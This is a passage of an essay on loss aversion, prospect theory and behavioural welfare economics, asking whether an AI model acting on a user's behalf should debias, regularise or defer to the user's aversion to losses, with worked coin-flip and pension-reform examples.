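Loss aversion also appears when researchers measure it more carefully. In *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) separated it from probability weighting and from curvature in the value function, using hypothetical choices by 266 students in Rotterdam. They found a λ between 1.25 and 1.45, both for stakes of around €10 and for stakes 200 times as large. With the other 1992 medians unchanged, a user with a λ of 1.25 would accept the $150/$100 coin flip, while a user with a λ of 1.45 would refuse it. This consistency across stakes makes it unlikely that loss aversion is just carelessness about small sums, but it could still be a mistake that people make at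 every scale.

An assistant could easily test this directly. It could offer a user who refuses the flip the same final sums as gains, with a choice between a sure $100 and an even chance of $250. If the user took the gamble, the assistant could show them both answers and ask which one they prefer to keep. If most people kept the gamble, that would be good evidence that loss aversion is an error. If they kept the refusal, or insisted that the two situations differ, that would be evidence that it isn't.

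The evidence that people see these attitudes as mistakes is weakest for general risk aversion. After two long sessions of reflection, the Cornell students did not, on average, decide that they had been too cautious.

Even a well-run test of this kind can't distinguish a person who rejects an argument from one who hasn't followed it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left more conflicts unresolved for the axioms that involve mixing lotteries, either because they cared less about those axioms or because they couldn't see the contradiction. A change of mind also doesn't show that the second choice is better, since Humphrey and Kruse's subjects switched in both directions. And some people may agree that their caution is excessive and wish they were free of it, but still dread the coin flip as much as before. For them, the test doesn't clearly show whether an assistant should follow their judgment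 or their feeling.

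## Can loss aversion and probability weighting be removed to reveal what a person values?

An assistant can show users their inconsistencies and let them choose again only if they are there to answer. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a doctor who has to choose a treatment now for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers contradict each other.

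Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed debiasing for situations like this. The doctor fits cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to the patient's answers, removes loss aversion and probability weighting from the fitted model, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. They recommend this only when nobody can correct the biases by talking with the patient.

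### Two questions that ought to agree

Decision analysts have two standard ways of measuring how much someone values an outcome. In the certainty equivalence method, the person states what sure amount would be as good as a given gamble. In the probability equivalence method, they state what chance of winning would make a gamble as good as a given sure amount. If people maximised expected utility, both methods would give the same utilities, but John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker showed in 1985 that the probability method gives systematically higher ones.

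For example, a hypothetical user might value every dollar equally and have the median loss aversion (λ) and decision weights from 1992. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, then $42 has a utility of 0.42 for this user.

- **Certainty question.** What sure sum is as good as an even chance of $100? The user counts from zero, gives the even chance a weight of 0.42 and answers $42. An analyst who assumes expected utility concludes that $42 has a utility of 0.50.
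- **Probability question.** What chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, is as good as a sure $42? The user now counts from the $42, so the gamble could gain them $58 or lose them $42. The loss weighs heavily, and they ask for a chance of about 70 percent. The analyst concludes that $42 has a utility of 0.70.

To correct the first answer, the analyst replaces the probability with its decision weight, which gives 0.42. For the second, let U be the utility of the sure amount and p the chance the user asks for. The user is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

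w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. Solving for U gives the correction formula:

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p))

With p at 0.70, this is 0.534 / (0.534 + 2.25 × 0.328), which is also 0.42.

The corrections are bound to work on a user invented to fit the model. Bleichrodt and colleagues applied them to data from 48 real participants, using the amounts of loss aversion and probability weighting that prospect theory suggests, and the discrepancy between the two methods disappeared.

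The corrections also depend on a guess about the reference point. If the invented user had seen smaller amounts as losses from $100 when answering the certainty question, the same answer of $42 would have given a corrected utility of about 0.55.

A larger test had mixed results. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) used five methods, in separate sessions, to measure how 65 economics students in Murcia valued two states of ill health. Of the theories they compared, prospect theory made the answers most consistent. But it improved on expected utility only when the students compared a gamble with a sure outcome, not when both options were gambles. An assistant might therefore get consistent answers without correction if it asked users to compare gambles with each other.

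The corrections can be large. Suppose an operation would either cure a patient's chronic illness or kill them, and the patient would accept it only if the chance of a cure were at least 90 percent. On the usual reading, living with the illness has a utility of 0.90, where full health is 1 and death is 0. With the 1992 medians, the formula lowers that to 0.65. A doctor who acted on the corrected figure would operate whenever the chance of a cure was above 65 percent, which could expose the patient to a risk of death of up to 35 percent when they would accept at most 10 percent.

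Bleichrodt and colleagues want to remove only the loss aversion that comes from irrelevant changes in how someone describes a decision. In a passage that Thoma quotes, they write that if there are "intrinsic reasons" why a loss is more serious than an equal gain, its extra weight is part of the person's genuine utility. But the formula uses a single λ for both kinds of loss aversion, and the patient's answer doesn't show how much of it is intrinsic.

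### Keeping the ends and changing the means

Debiasing overrides people's choices for their own good, which is paternalism. Thoma lists four common reasons to let people judge their own good. Well-being may consist in getting what one prefers. People usually know better than officials what is good for them. The state should not favour one idea of the good life over another. And overriding someone's judgement may be wrong in itself, because it is insulting or intrudes on a decision that is theirs to make.

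These reasons have less force against means paternalism, which leaves a person's ends alone. Someone who takes a useless medicine to be healthy gains nothing from getting more of it, and a doctor may well know better than they do what it does. But this defence succeeds only if the adviser can reliably discover the person's ends and choose better means than the person would. Thoma imagines two roads that lead equally well to the same destination. An official who makes a driver take one road instead of the other respects the driver's choice of destination but does them no good.

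Most attempts to correct inconsistent choices fail because nobody can tell which choice was the mistake. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Loss aversion, as CPT models it, is a good explanation of the gap. Sellers think of parting with the mug as a loss, and dividing their price of $7.12 by a λ of 2.25 gives $3.16, almost exactly the choosers' figure. But this doesn't show that owners are wrong to be more attached to what they have, so it doesn't justify a debiaser in concluding that the mug is really worth about $3 to these students.

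### What the corrected utilities measure

Thoma first objects that the corrected utilities may leave out some of what a person cares about. Some people enjoy the thrill of a gamble or hate the uncertainty, and Stefánsson and Bradley think that people can value chances for their own sake. Thoma imagines two people who make the same choices, so the same CPT model fits both. One cares only about money, while the other also cares about the probability of avoiding any loss. Debiasing might help the first person, but it would ignore one of the second person's goals.

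An analyst would have to know which of these concerns a person has before redescribing the outcomes to include them. Thoma raises the same objection about λ, the loss aversion parameter. She adds that the exception for intrinsic loss aversion assumes that genuine values never depend on how a decision is framed. That assumption restricts which ends people may have, which a means paternalist is not supposed to do.

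Her remaining worry is that the utility curve left after debiasing could still contain some pure risk attitude.

Debiasers have some good evidence on this last point. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, measured the utility of money in four ways:

- People judged how strongly they preferred one sum to another, without any risk or choice. A typical judgement of this kind is whether the step from $0 to $10 matters more than the step from $100 to $110.
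- They compared gambles that all had the same probabilities, so that the decision weights cancelled out.
- They gave sure equivalents for gambles with a one-third chance of the better prize.
- They gave sure equivalents for gambles with a two-thirds chance of it.

Abdellaoui and colleagues found that the first three measurements agreed with each other but not with the last when they assumed expected utility, and that all four agreed when they assumed prospect theory. The 1992 weighting formula shows why only the last measurement changed. It leaves a one-third chance almost the same, at 0.336, but reduces a two-thirds chance to 0.513.

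The corrected utilities matched judgements made without risk, which would be hard to explain if those utilities still contained much dislike of risk. But as Thoma points out, the gambles had only two outcomes, both gains. The experiment therefore supports removing probability weighting when measuring how much people value gains, but it provides no evidence on whether loss aversion (λ) is a bias.

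### The Cookie Monster's 47 cookies

Thoma's second objection applies even if the corrected utilities measure a person's ends perfectly. The Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally, can have 47 cookies for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100. He takes the 47, and would switch to the gamble only if the sure offer fell below 45. His cousin, the Cookie Aficionado, also values every cookie equally but would take the gamble unless the sure offer were above 50. Thoma thinks neither is irrational; they pursue the same ends with different amounts of caution.

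Both can also satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. The Aficionado's utility can rise in a straight line with the number of cookies. The Monster's can follow a curve such as (cookies/100)^0.87, which gives 47 cookies a utility of about 0.52 and the gamble a utility of 0.50. The axioms require his choices to fit some curve, but that curve doesn't have to match how much he values cookies.

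A debiaser who knew that the Monster valued all cookies equally would use the straight line, calculate that the gamble yields 50 cookies on average, and choose it for him. That choice would impose the Aficionado's attitude on the Monster, whose own attitude was permissible, much as the official imposes the right-hand road.

Debiasers can reply that they correct only people who violate the axioms, and the Monster doesn't violate them. Thoma accepts that people who do are making some mistake, but denies that the whole effect of λ and the decision weights must be a mistake. The whole effect would be a mistake only if everyone were trying to be neutral about risk and failing. Someone who revised their own choices to fit the axioms might well remain cautious, like the Cornell students who removed most of their inconsistencies without becoming noticeably bolder.

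A debiaser could also insist that rational people must be neutral about risks to what they value. This position is coherent, but it goes beyond the axioms and needs its own defence. The legal scholar Matthew Adler calls a similar assumption about well-being "Bernoulli".

The issue matters more if the corrected utility curve contains little caution, and several experiments described in Wakker's *Papers, Books, & Their Abstracts* suggest that this is often the case. One, published in 2021, found that the utility of money is closer to a straight line than economists used to think. Another found that reference points entirely explained Rabin's paradox about small and large bets, with no contribution from the utility curve or probability weighting. Rodríguez Puerta and Pinto Prades (2025), in *Can reference-dependent loss aversion explain choice behaviour?*, go further with a model in which people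 maximise their average payoff whenever the reference point stays the same across choices. If results like these are right, an assistant that debiases people's choices comes close to telling everyone to maximise average winnings, at least for modest sums.

### Does the model fit well enough to correct anyone?

Glenn Harrison and Don Ross argued in 2017 that the evidence for CPT is inconclusive. Thoma reports that they think rank-dependent utility, which has probability weighting but no reference point or loss aversion, fits the data from well-designed experiments better. If so, λ may partly measure the curvature of the utility function, and removing λ would take away some of what the person values.

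Bernheim and Sprenger challenged the part that the two theories share. They claimed in 2020 to have shown that the weight people give an outcome doesn't depend on its rank among the possible outcomes. Wakker replied that their experiment captured well-known rules of thumb, not genuine preferences. His criticism may be fair, but it also raises a problem for debiasing, because an analyst who uses a patient's survey answers needs to know whether those answers express preferences or rules of thumb.

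Thoma's objections don't depend on this dispute, since she assumes for the sake of argument that CPT describes people correctly. Harrison and Ross add the practical point that even someone who accepts debiasing in principle needs to be sure that the model identifies the correct source of a person's caution before removing part of that caution.

### The closest-fitting expected utility model

Thoma prefers an approach that Harrison and Ng suggested in a 2016 paper on insurance. The adviser finds the expected utility model that comes closest to the person's actual choices and follows it. This makes the choices consistent while changing as few of them as possible.

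The invented user shows how far the two approaches can differ. The user's answers implied that $42 had a utility of 0.50 or 0.70, depending on the question, so a closest-fitting model would put it somewhere between. The debiased utility is 0.42, which is below both. Suppose the user can have $42 for certain or a 46 percent chance of $100. Both answers imply that the user would keep the $42, because they would want at least a 50 percent chance to give it up, but an assistant that debiased them would gamble.

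If the chance of $100 were 60 percent, the answers would conflict, and any choice would go against one of them. Li, Li and Wakker (2014) use four thought experiments in *If nudge cannot be applied* to argue that an adviser can't always avoid the question of whether to go against a client's stated preference, and this example supports them. But the example justifies overriding the client only where the client's own answers disagree.

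On the $150/$100 coin flip, the closest-fitting model may still refuse. Take the simpler user from earlier, who values every dollar equally, has a λ of 2.25 and doesn't weight probabilities. Debiasing values the flip at +25 and accepts it. Suppose the assistant instead fits a smooth curve to the user's choices:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax)

where x is the change in the user's money. This user will risk $100 only for a gain of more than $225, which makes a about 0.0053. On that curve, taking the flip is as bad as losing about $14 for certain, so the assistant refuses.

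The same curve fits badly at other stakes. An assistant using it would risk $10 to win $11, though the user would want to win more than $22.50. It would also refuse to risk $132 for any prize, though the user would take that risk to win anything above $297. If the assistant instead fitted one smooth curve to bets of many sizes, it might accept the coin flip to win $150 or lose $100, which the user would reject.

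A curve with a kink at the user's present wealth, below which each dollar counts 2.25 times as much as above it, would match all of these choices. It would also satisfy the axioms as long as the kink stayed fixed. But if the user became $1,000 richer, both results of the flip would lie above the kink, so the assistant would accept the flip while the user would still refuse it. If the assistant moved the kink whenever the user's wealth changed, it would be deferring to the user's loss aversion.

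The closest-fitting model can match either of the user's two Allais choices but not both, and nothing in the choices shows which one to change. Debiasing does show which, because it uses an estimate of how much the user values the prizes. The closest-fitting model also preserves mistaken caution if the mistake is consistent enough to look like a taste. Thoma accepts this weakness because an adviser who can't tell a mistake from a taste has no good reason to override either.

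### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object to the whole idea of recovering true preferences from behaviour. They argue that it pictures each person as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. Economists who use this picture rarely explain how the inner agent reasons or why its reasoning would produce consistent preferences.

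"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes an imaginary person called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner might be too, because no fact or calculation determines how much he should want cake. Similarly, a user who knew the odds perfectly and made no arithmetic mistakes might still mind losing $100 more than they would enjoy winning $150.

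Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as picking the more expensive tariff when energy companies sell an identical product at different prices. Price ranks the tariffs objectively, regardless of the customer's perceptions, but there is no such ranking for accepting or refusing the coin flip.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman had defended a version of this approach. His paper *On the Econ within* (2016) questions critics' claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and little evidence behind them. A more recent reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. On the structural account, an adviser can ask what the person's preferences would be if they were coherent, without assuming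 that an inner agent already has them.

This seems a good answer to the objection about an inner agent, since we can point out a contradiction in someone's beliefs without imagining a consistent believer inside them. But it doesn't justify debiasing, because a person's preferences can usually become coherent in more than one way. The Cookie Monster and the Aficionado are both coherent, yet debiasing always turns the first into the second. Some economists avoid the problem by judging welfare without assuming that true preferences exist.

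An adviser could ask a person which coherent preferences they would choose, but Thoma points out that asking arguably removes the need for paternalism. When the adviser can't ask, as with the unconscious patient, the adviser also can't find out whether the person's loss aversion (λ) expresses a value. Bleichrodt and colleagues would use their corrections only when the person can't be asked, which will seldom be the case for AI assistants because most can talk to their users. If an assistant is likely to act while its user is asleep or out of reach, it can ask beforehand how much the user minds losses and whether they want it to act on that.

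## How can welfare be judged when it is unclear whether loss aversion is an error?

An assistant that asks about losses may get no stable answer, because the user may choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In an example from Sugden's *Debiasing or regularisation* (2022), you have unexpectedly won a competition and can take either €100 for certain or an even chance of €250 or nothing. You might see both prizes as gains and take the chance. Or you might feel that you are already €100 better off and decline to risk it for another €150, the same sums as in the $150/$100 coin flip. Sugden compares this to the drawing that looks like a vase or like two faces. Neither way of seeing it is the correct one, so he thinks it is a mistake to ask which choice shows your true preference.

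Economists still need to judge whether people are better off, and some have looked for ways to do so without first deciding whether loss aversion is an error.

### Ranking options by consistent choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, look at everything a person does when two options are both available. They separate the options from the frame, which is any circumstance, such as wording, that affects the choice without affecting how well off the person ends up. Their rule is roughly this:

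x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available

Under this rule, neither of the competition winner's options is better, because the winner takes the gamble in one frame and the €100 in the other.

The rule does rank more lopsided offers. Suppose the simpler user from earlier, who values every dollar equally, has a λ of 2.25 and does not weight probabilities, can choose between $100 for certain and an even chance of a larger prize. If they see only gains, they gamble whenever the prize is above $200. If they see the $100 as already theirs, they gamble only when the prize is above $325. Under the rule, the gamble is therefore better above $325 and the sure $100 is better below $200. Between those figures, which is where the $250 prize falls, the rule does not rank the two options.

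An assistant could harm the user if it chose freely between the options in such a pair. For this user, a 50% chance of $250 is unranked against any sure sum between about $77 and $125. The assistant could swap the user's sure $110 for the gamble, then swap the gamble for a sure $100. Neither swap breaks the rule, but the user ends up $10 worse off. To prevent this, the assistant would have to remember what the user had given up and refuse any swap for something clearly worse than that.

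Observing the user in more frames doesn't help, since each new frame can only remove rankings. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, cite Benkert and Netzer's argument that these gaps make the rule of little use for many policy questions. They also report a criticism by Masatlioglu and colleagues that consistent choices may just reflect inattention, since a person who never notices y will always choose x, even if they would prefer y.

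### Choices made under a misunderstanding

Before they apply the rule, Bernheim and Rangel set aside choices that are clearly mistakes. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because they don't know the pies contain no meat. In 2016, Bernheim proposed a test for mistakes with two conditions. The person must have relied on a description of the options that conflicts with the information available to them, and they would have chosen differently without that error.

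In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) recounts Bernheim's reasoning that people deserve more deference about their ends than about their means. In Bernheim's example, Norma prefers apples to pears but picks a red box containing a pear over a yellow box containing an apple. Her choice of box is not evidence that she prefers pears.

The test would exclude a user who refuses the coin flip because they misread the possible loss as $1,000, but not one who knows the stakes and the odds and still refuses. The second user would have $100 less after losing, so calling it a loss is accurate. A user who overestimates how much they would regret losing is a harder case, because they may have no information that contradicts their forecast. If the assistant supplied that information and the user ignored it, there would be a stronger case for excluding them.

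Sugden doubts that the test is well defined. To apply it, we must know which description of the options the person used, and some people may not choose by describing options and evaluating them. He gives the example of probability weighting, which people show even when they clearly know the true odds.

Sunstein objects that few choices concern only ultimate ends. Even Norma's taste for apples probably serves some further purpose, such as pleasure or health. Hardly anyone wants $100 for its own sake either. Refusing the coin flip is therefore partly a judgement about means, and we can't use the distinction between ends and means to decide which of them λ belongs to.

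### Valuing the opportunity to choose

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging welfare by people's opportunities rather than their preferences. Under his Opportunity Criterion, a person is better off when they keep every option they had and gain at least one more. Thoma explains that this fits his view that economists should address individual citizens and show each of them what they stand to gain. On this view, anyone can see the advantage of having more to choose from, even if their preferences are inconsistent.

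Under this criterion, an assistant should pass the coin flip on to the user, who can then accept or refuse it. An assistant that always refuses such offers, or always accepts them, takes away that choice. Passing the offer on is therefore better than either policy, whatever the value of λ and whatever it represents. The assistant should also not hide offers it expects the user to dislike, and should let the user take back control.

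But people delegate decisions because they don't want to make all of them. Delegation can satisfy the criterion if the user can withdraw it, since being able to hand over a decision is a further option. Once the user has delegated the coin flip, however, the criterion doesn't settle whether the assistant should accept or refuse it, because "always accept" and "always refuse" each leave out something the other includes.

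For delegated decisions, Sugden accepts what he calls regularisation. A financial adviser can turn a client's inconsistent answers into a consistent model of the client's attitude to risk, without claiming to have found the client's true preferences. The calculation can be the same as in debiasing, with λ set to 1, but the adviser presents the result as their own judgement about how to be consistent. This is more honest than debiasing, though it gives limited protection to a user who dislikes losses, because the assistant may still accept a flip that the user would refuse.

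Thoma replies that Sugden's criticisms don't justify giving up on ranking options. She agrees with him that people who choose inconsistently have no complete set of hidden true preferences. But Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't require such preferences if we think of welfare in terms of more basic desires. A person may want a snack to be cheap, healthy and tasty without having an exact rate for trading these off. If their choice depends on which snack is at eye level, each choice may be a reasonable balance of those desires. But if they choose one snack over another wherever the snacks are placed, that snack probably serves their desires better.

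On this view, the user who refuses the coin flip wants more money and also wants to keep what they have, and the wording determines which desire they act on. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is right to leave the flip unranked, because nothing about the user determines whether accepting or refusing is better for them. Thoma also notes that Sugden's own criterion leaves many cases unranked, so it has no obvious practical advantage. Her remaining worry is that Bernheim's test still permits means paternalism. She asks why we should defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them but not to people who are wrong about how to get it.

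She successfully defends the rule against the objection that it needs an inner rational agent. But her defence is little help to an assistant that must accept or refuse before the user returns.

### Calculating both answers

In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2026) calculate a policy's effects twice, once assuming that reference dependence is a bias and once assuming that it is a preference, then see whether the answers agree.

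In their model, a person chooses an amount x of some good, has y left to spend on everything else, and compares x with a reference point r. The person acts to maximise

u(x) + y + v(x, r)

where v is the feeling of gain or loss. Their welfare is

u(x) + y + πv(x, r)

The weight π sets how much the feeling of loss counts towards welfare, from 0 if the feeling is treated as a bias to 1 if it counts in full. The analyst has to choose π by making a moral judgement, not by estimating a probability.

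A change in the reference point can affect welfare in two ways. The direct effect is the change in the feeling of gain or loss while behaviour stays the same. The behavioural effect is the change in welfare that comes from people acting differently. For someone who is not exactly at the reference point, a small increase in r changes welfare by

πvᵣ − (1 − π)vₓxᵣ

Here vᵣ and vₓ are the changes in the feeling as r and x rise, and xᵣ is the change in the person's choice as r rises. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the behavioural effect. If the feeling is a preference, only the direct effect counts, because someone who is already choosing what is best for them gains almost nothing from a slight change in behaviour. If it is a bias, only the behavioural effect counts instead, because the person was choosing badly to begin with.

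Reck and Seibold apply this to German workers born in 1946. Official pension letters presented 65 as the normal retirement age, and workers were about thirty times as likely to retire in the month they reached it as the surrounding pattern would predict, even though the pension rules gave them a financial reason to keep working. Reck and Seibold attribute this to people experiencing work after the normal age as a loss of leisure. In a 2023 working-paper version, they estimate that this feeling has the same effect on workers as losing 46 percent of their gross wage.

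They then simulate two reforms, each of which delays retirement by an average of 4.5 months. One raises the normal retirement age to 66. The other leaves it at 65 but increases the reward for working longer, from 6 percent of the pension per year of delay to about 10.4 percent. The results are in euros per worker, valued at age 65:

| | Normal age raised to 66 | Larger reward for delay |
|---|---|---|
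| Pension system's finances | +6,358 | −1,741 |
| Workers' welfare, if a bias | +1,280 | +9,960 |
| Workers' welfare, if a preference | +2,391 | +1,217 |
| Total, if a bias | +7,638 | +8,219 |
| Total, if a preference | +8,749 | −523 |

Raising the normal retirement age is an improvement whether the feeling of loss is a bias or a preference. If it is a bias, people were retiring too early by their own standards, and the reform corrects this. If it is a preference, people who work past 65 feel less of a loss because they are less far past the normal age, or no longer past it. The larger reward is a clear improvement only if the feeling is a bias, because otherwise it pays people to do something that really does feel like a loss to them.

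The table shows the gains from a higher normal retirement age when pensions at any given retirement age stay the same, but governments usually cut those pensions when they raise the normal age. The total is the same with such a cut, but the average worker loses €2,379 if the feeling is a bias and €1,268 if it is a preference.

The model also implies that governments should keep raising the normal retirement age, which is hard to believe. Reck and Seibold therefore let people in the model also feel a loss of income if they retire before that age. On their preferred estimates, if these feelings are a bias, raising the age to 66 is still worth €7,630 per worker and the best age is above 68. If they are a preference, the rise is worth only €2,713 and the best age is slightly below 66, so a small increase is the only one that both assumptions support.

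This model has no risk, but the coin flip shows the same problem with incentives. Suppose somebody pays the simpler user $24 to take the flip, win or lose. The user now stands to win $174 or lose $76 and accepts, because 0.5 × 174 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 76 = +1.5. If loss aversion is a bias, the user gains $49 on average, for a net gain of $25 after subtracting the payment. If it is a preference, the user's benefit is worth only $1.50, for a net loss of $22.50.

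In the paper's supplemental appendix, Reck and Seibold connect their method to Bernheim and Rangel's. Setting π to 1 is equivalent to counting only the choices people make while they feel gains and losses, and setting it to 0 to counting only those they would make without those feelings. Counting both sets of choices gives Bernheim and Rangel's incomplete ranking.

They also argue that a reference point is not itself a frame, because it may affect how well off someone is. This matters when a user's starting position actually changes. A user who refuses to risk money they have long owned, but gambles with a new prize, may be facing different options in the two cases. If so, refusing the original coin flip is better under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, rather than unranked, because the user always refuses it.

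### Acting on a degree of confidence

When the two assumptions disagree, an assistant could ask how likely each is to be right. Suppose only λ is in dispute, so that the assistant uses the true odds and the 1992 exponent of 0.88 in either case. The coin flip is then worth about +12.3 if λ is an error and about −23.6 if it is a value. If the assistant's confidence that λ is an error is q, accepting is better when

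12.3q − 23.6(1 − q) > 0

which requires q to be above 23.6 / 35.9, or about 66 percent.

This amounts to acting on an average of the two possible values of λ, 1 and 2.25, weighted by their probabilities. At 66 percent confidence that the loss aversion is an error, the average is about 1.43, the λ at which the flip breaks even. An assistant needs much stronger evidence of error to overrule a very loss-averse user than a mildly loss-averse one. The threshold falls to 55 percent at the meta-analytic mean λ of 1.955, and to about 5 percent at a λ of 1.45.

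The reflection experiments hardly tested loss aversion, so any value of q would be largely a guess. A deeper problem, even with a well-supported q, is that +12.3 and −23.6 may not be on the same scale.

Multiplying all the utilities in either account by the same positive number doesn't change any choice it predicts. The 66 percent threshold depends on assuming that winning $150 is worth the same in both accounts and that λ makes losses worse. We could equally assume that losing $100 is equally bad in both and that λ makes gains count for less. The flip would then be worth −23.6 / 2.25, or about −10.5, if λ is a value, and the threshold would fall to 46 percent. An assistant that is 55 percent confident that λ is an error would refuse the flip on the first scale and accept it on the second, and we can't tell from the user's choices which scale is right.

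Naik and Reck face the same difficulty when they model a planner who doesn't know which frame reveals a person's real preferences. They prove that a planner who weighs the possibilities in the standard way must be using a common scale, but the proof doesn't show which one. They compare this to deciding how much one person's gain matters against another person's loss.

If welfare is measured in money, the flip is as good as a sure gain of about $17 on the error account and as bad as a sure loss of about $14 on the value account, which gives a threshold of 45 percent. But Naik and Reck show that money works as a common measure only if the person starts equally well off on both accounts and any given sum adds the same amount of welfare on both. The second condition may hold here for an extra dollar, but it fails for a lost dollar because the two accounts disagree about how much losing it matters.

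Naik and Reck also consider a planner who can't settle on a single probability and so judges each option by the least favourable probability they find plausible. An assistant that thinks q is between 50 and 80 percent should then use 50 and refuse. If it has no idea what q is, it should accept only bets that are favourable on both accounts. This last version avoids the problem of scale, since rescaling can't turn a bad bet into a good one. However, it always follows the more cautious account, so the assistant would be adopting a strong aversion to risk of its own to decide how to treat the user's.

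These calculations also assume there is a fact about whether the user's loss aversion is an error. Sugden denies this, and on Thoma's account there may be no such fact for a user whose desires are imprecise. If there is no such fact, the weights are the assistant's own judgement of how much each way of choosing should count, and the assistant could not correct them by gathering more data about the user.

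If there is a fact about whether λ is an error, it is worth some trouble to discover. At 66 percent confidence that λ is an error, accepting and refusing the flip both have an average value of about 0. An assistant that could learn the truth first would accept only if λ was an error, in which case the flip is worth 12.3, so the average value would be 0.66 × 12.3, or about 8. A question to the user will rarely be that informative, but it usually takes very little effort.

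## Should an assistant that makes many decisions judge each risk alone?

So far we have considered a user who faces the coin flip only once. Someone who lets an assistant look after their savings, insurance and purchases will face hundreds of similar offers, and refusals that each seem reasonable can add up to a poor policy.

### One bet or a hundred

The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), recalls offering some colleagues a bet. They would win $200 if a coin landed on the side they chose and lose $100 if it didn't. One colleague refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take a hundred such bets.

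A hundred of the $150/$100 flips gain $2,500 on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is $125 for one flip. It grows with the square root of the number of independent flips, so for a hundred it is 10 × $125 = $1,250. An overall loss means winning 39 flips or fewer, which has a 1.8 percent chance.

Samuelson thought his colleague was contradicting himself. After 99 bets, the colleague would refuse the last one if he could, because he refuses single bets, so he should prefer a series of 99 to a series of 100. The same reasoning applies to the 99th bet, then the 98th, and so on until none is left.

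This argument assumes that the colleague maximises expected utility and that he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series, from nearly $10,000 poorer to nearly $20,000 richer. Samuelson admits in his last footnote that a long series might suit someone who would accept single bets once they were richer.

The simpler user from earlier, with a λ of 2.25, can be such a person if they count gains and losses from what they had before the first flip.

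- One flip is worth −37.5, as before.
- Two flips are worth 0.25 × 300 + 0.5 × 50 − 0.25 × 2.25 × 200 = −12.5.
- Three flips are worth about +4.7.
- A hundred flips are worth about +2,487.

This user refuses one flip or two but accepts three. Samuelson's argument fails here because a user who wins the first flip is $150 ahead, can't fall below the starting point on the next one, and so wants to play it. The user's choices are also consistent with expected utility theory, since a utility function can have a kink at their starting wealth. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) cites examples of this kind from the 1980s. Samuelson's colleague said he would refuse two bets as well as one, but someone like this user would do that only if their λ were above 3.

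The defence is weaker if the user's reference point moves. A user who measures gains and losses from their new total after every flip will want to refuse each remaining flip, even though they gladly agreed to all hundred.

### Rabin's theorem

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, thinks refusing the single bet is the strange choice if a concave utility function is supposed to explain it. His calibration theorem, described earlier for people who refuse a small bet at every level of wealth, also has a version for people who refuse it only below a certain level. Suppose an expected utility maximiser won't risk $100 on a coin flip to win $125 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $100,000. If they have $90,000, they must also refuse to risk $600 on a coin flip to win $36 billion.

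Anyone who won't risk $100 to win $150 won't risk it to win $125 either, so the example applies to this user unless their refusal depends on exactly how rich they are. Samuelson's colleague would refuse at every level of wealth only if a dollar were worth about 8 × 10²⁰ times as much to him when he was $10,000 poorer.

Samuelson suspected that people like his colleague treat very small chances of loss as if they were zero. Rabin replies that they may as well do so in this case. A hundred of the colleague's bets have a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money and a 1 in 62,000 chance of losing more than $1,000. The $150/$100 flip is less generous, and a hundred flips have about a 1 in 570 chance of losing more than $1,000. That is still a small risk for an average gain of $2,500, but some people can't ignore it.

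Whelan finds that Samuelson was right about people with very little money and a smooth utility curve. He uses a standard family of curves on which people become less cautious as they get richer. One of them, u(W) = −1/W, implies somewhat more caution than the logarithm. A person with this curve needs total wealth of $600 to accept one $150/$100 flip, $622 to accept two and $1,012 to accept ten. Someone with $610 would therefore take one flip and refuse two. But these sums are meant to include future earnings, so hardly anyone is that poor. Whelan calculates that a person with $10,001 would have to be far more risk-averse to refuse one of Samuelson's bets than to refuse a hundred.

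An assistant should therefore not treat a refused coin flip as evidence about how much the user values money in general. If it fitted a smooth utility curve to a few refusals of small bets and used that curve to invest the user's pension, it would turn down almost any risk. Rabin attributes these refusals to people being averse to losses and judging each risk in isolation.

### How people group their choices

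Judging each risky choice alone is narrow bracketing, and it can cost people money whatever their attitude to risk. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), repeated an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people make two choices on the same page:

- (A) a sure gain of £2.40, or (B) a 25 percent chance of gaining £10;
- (C) a sure loss of £7.50, or (D) a 75 percent chance of losing £10.

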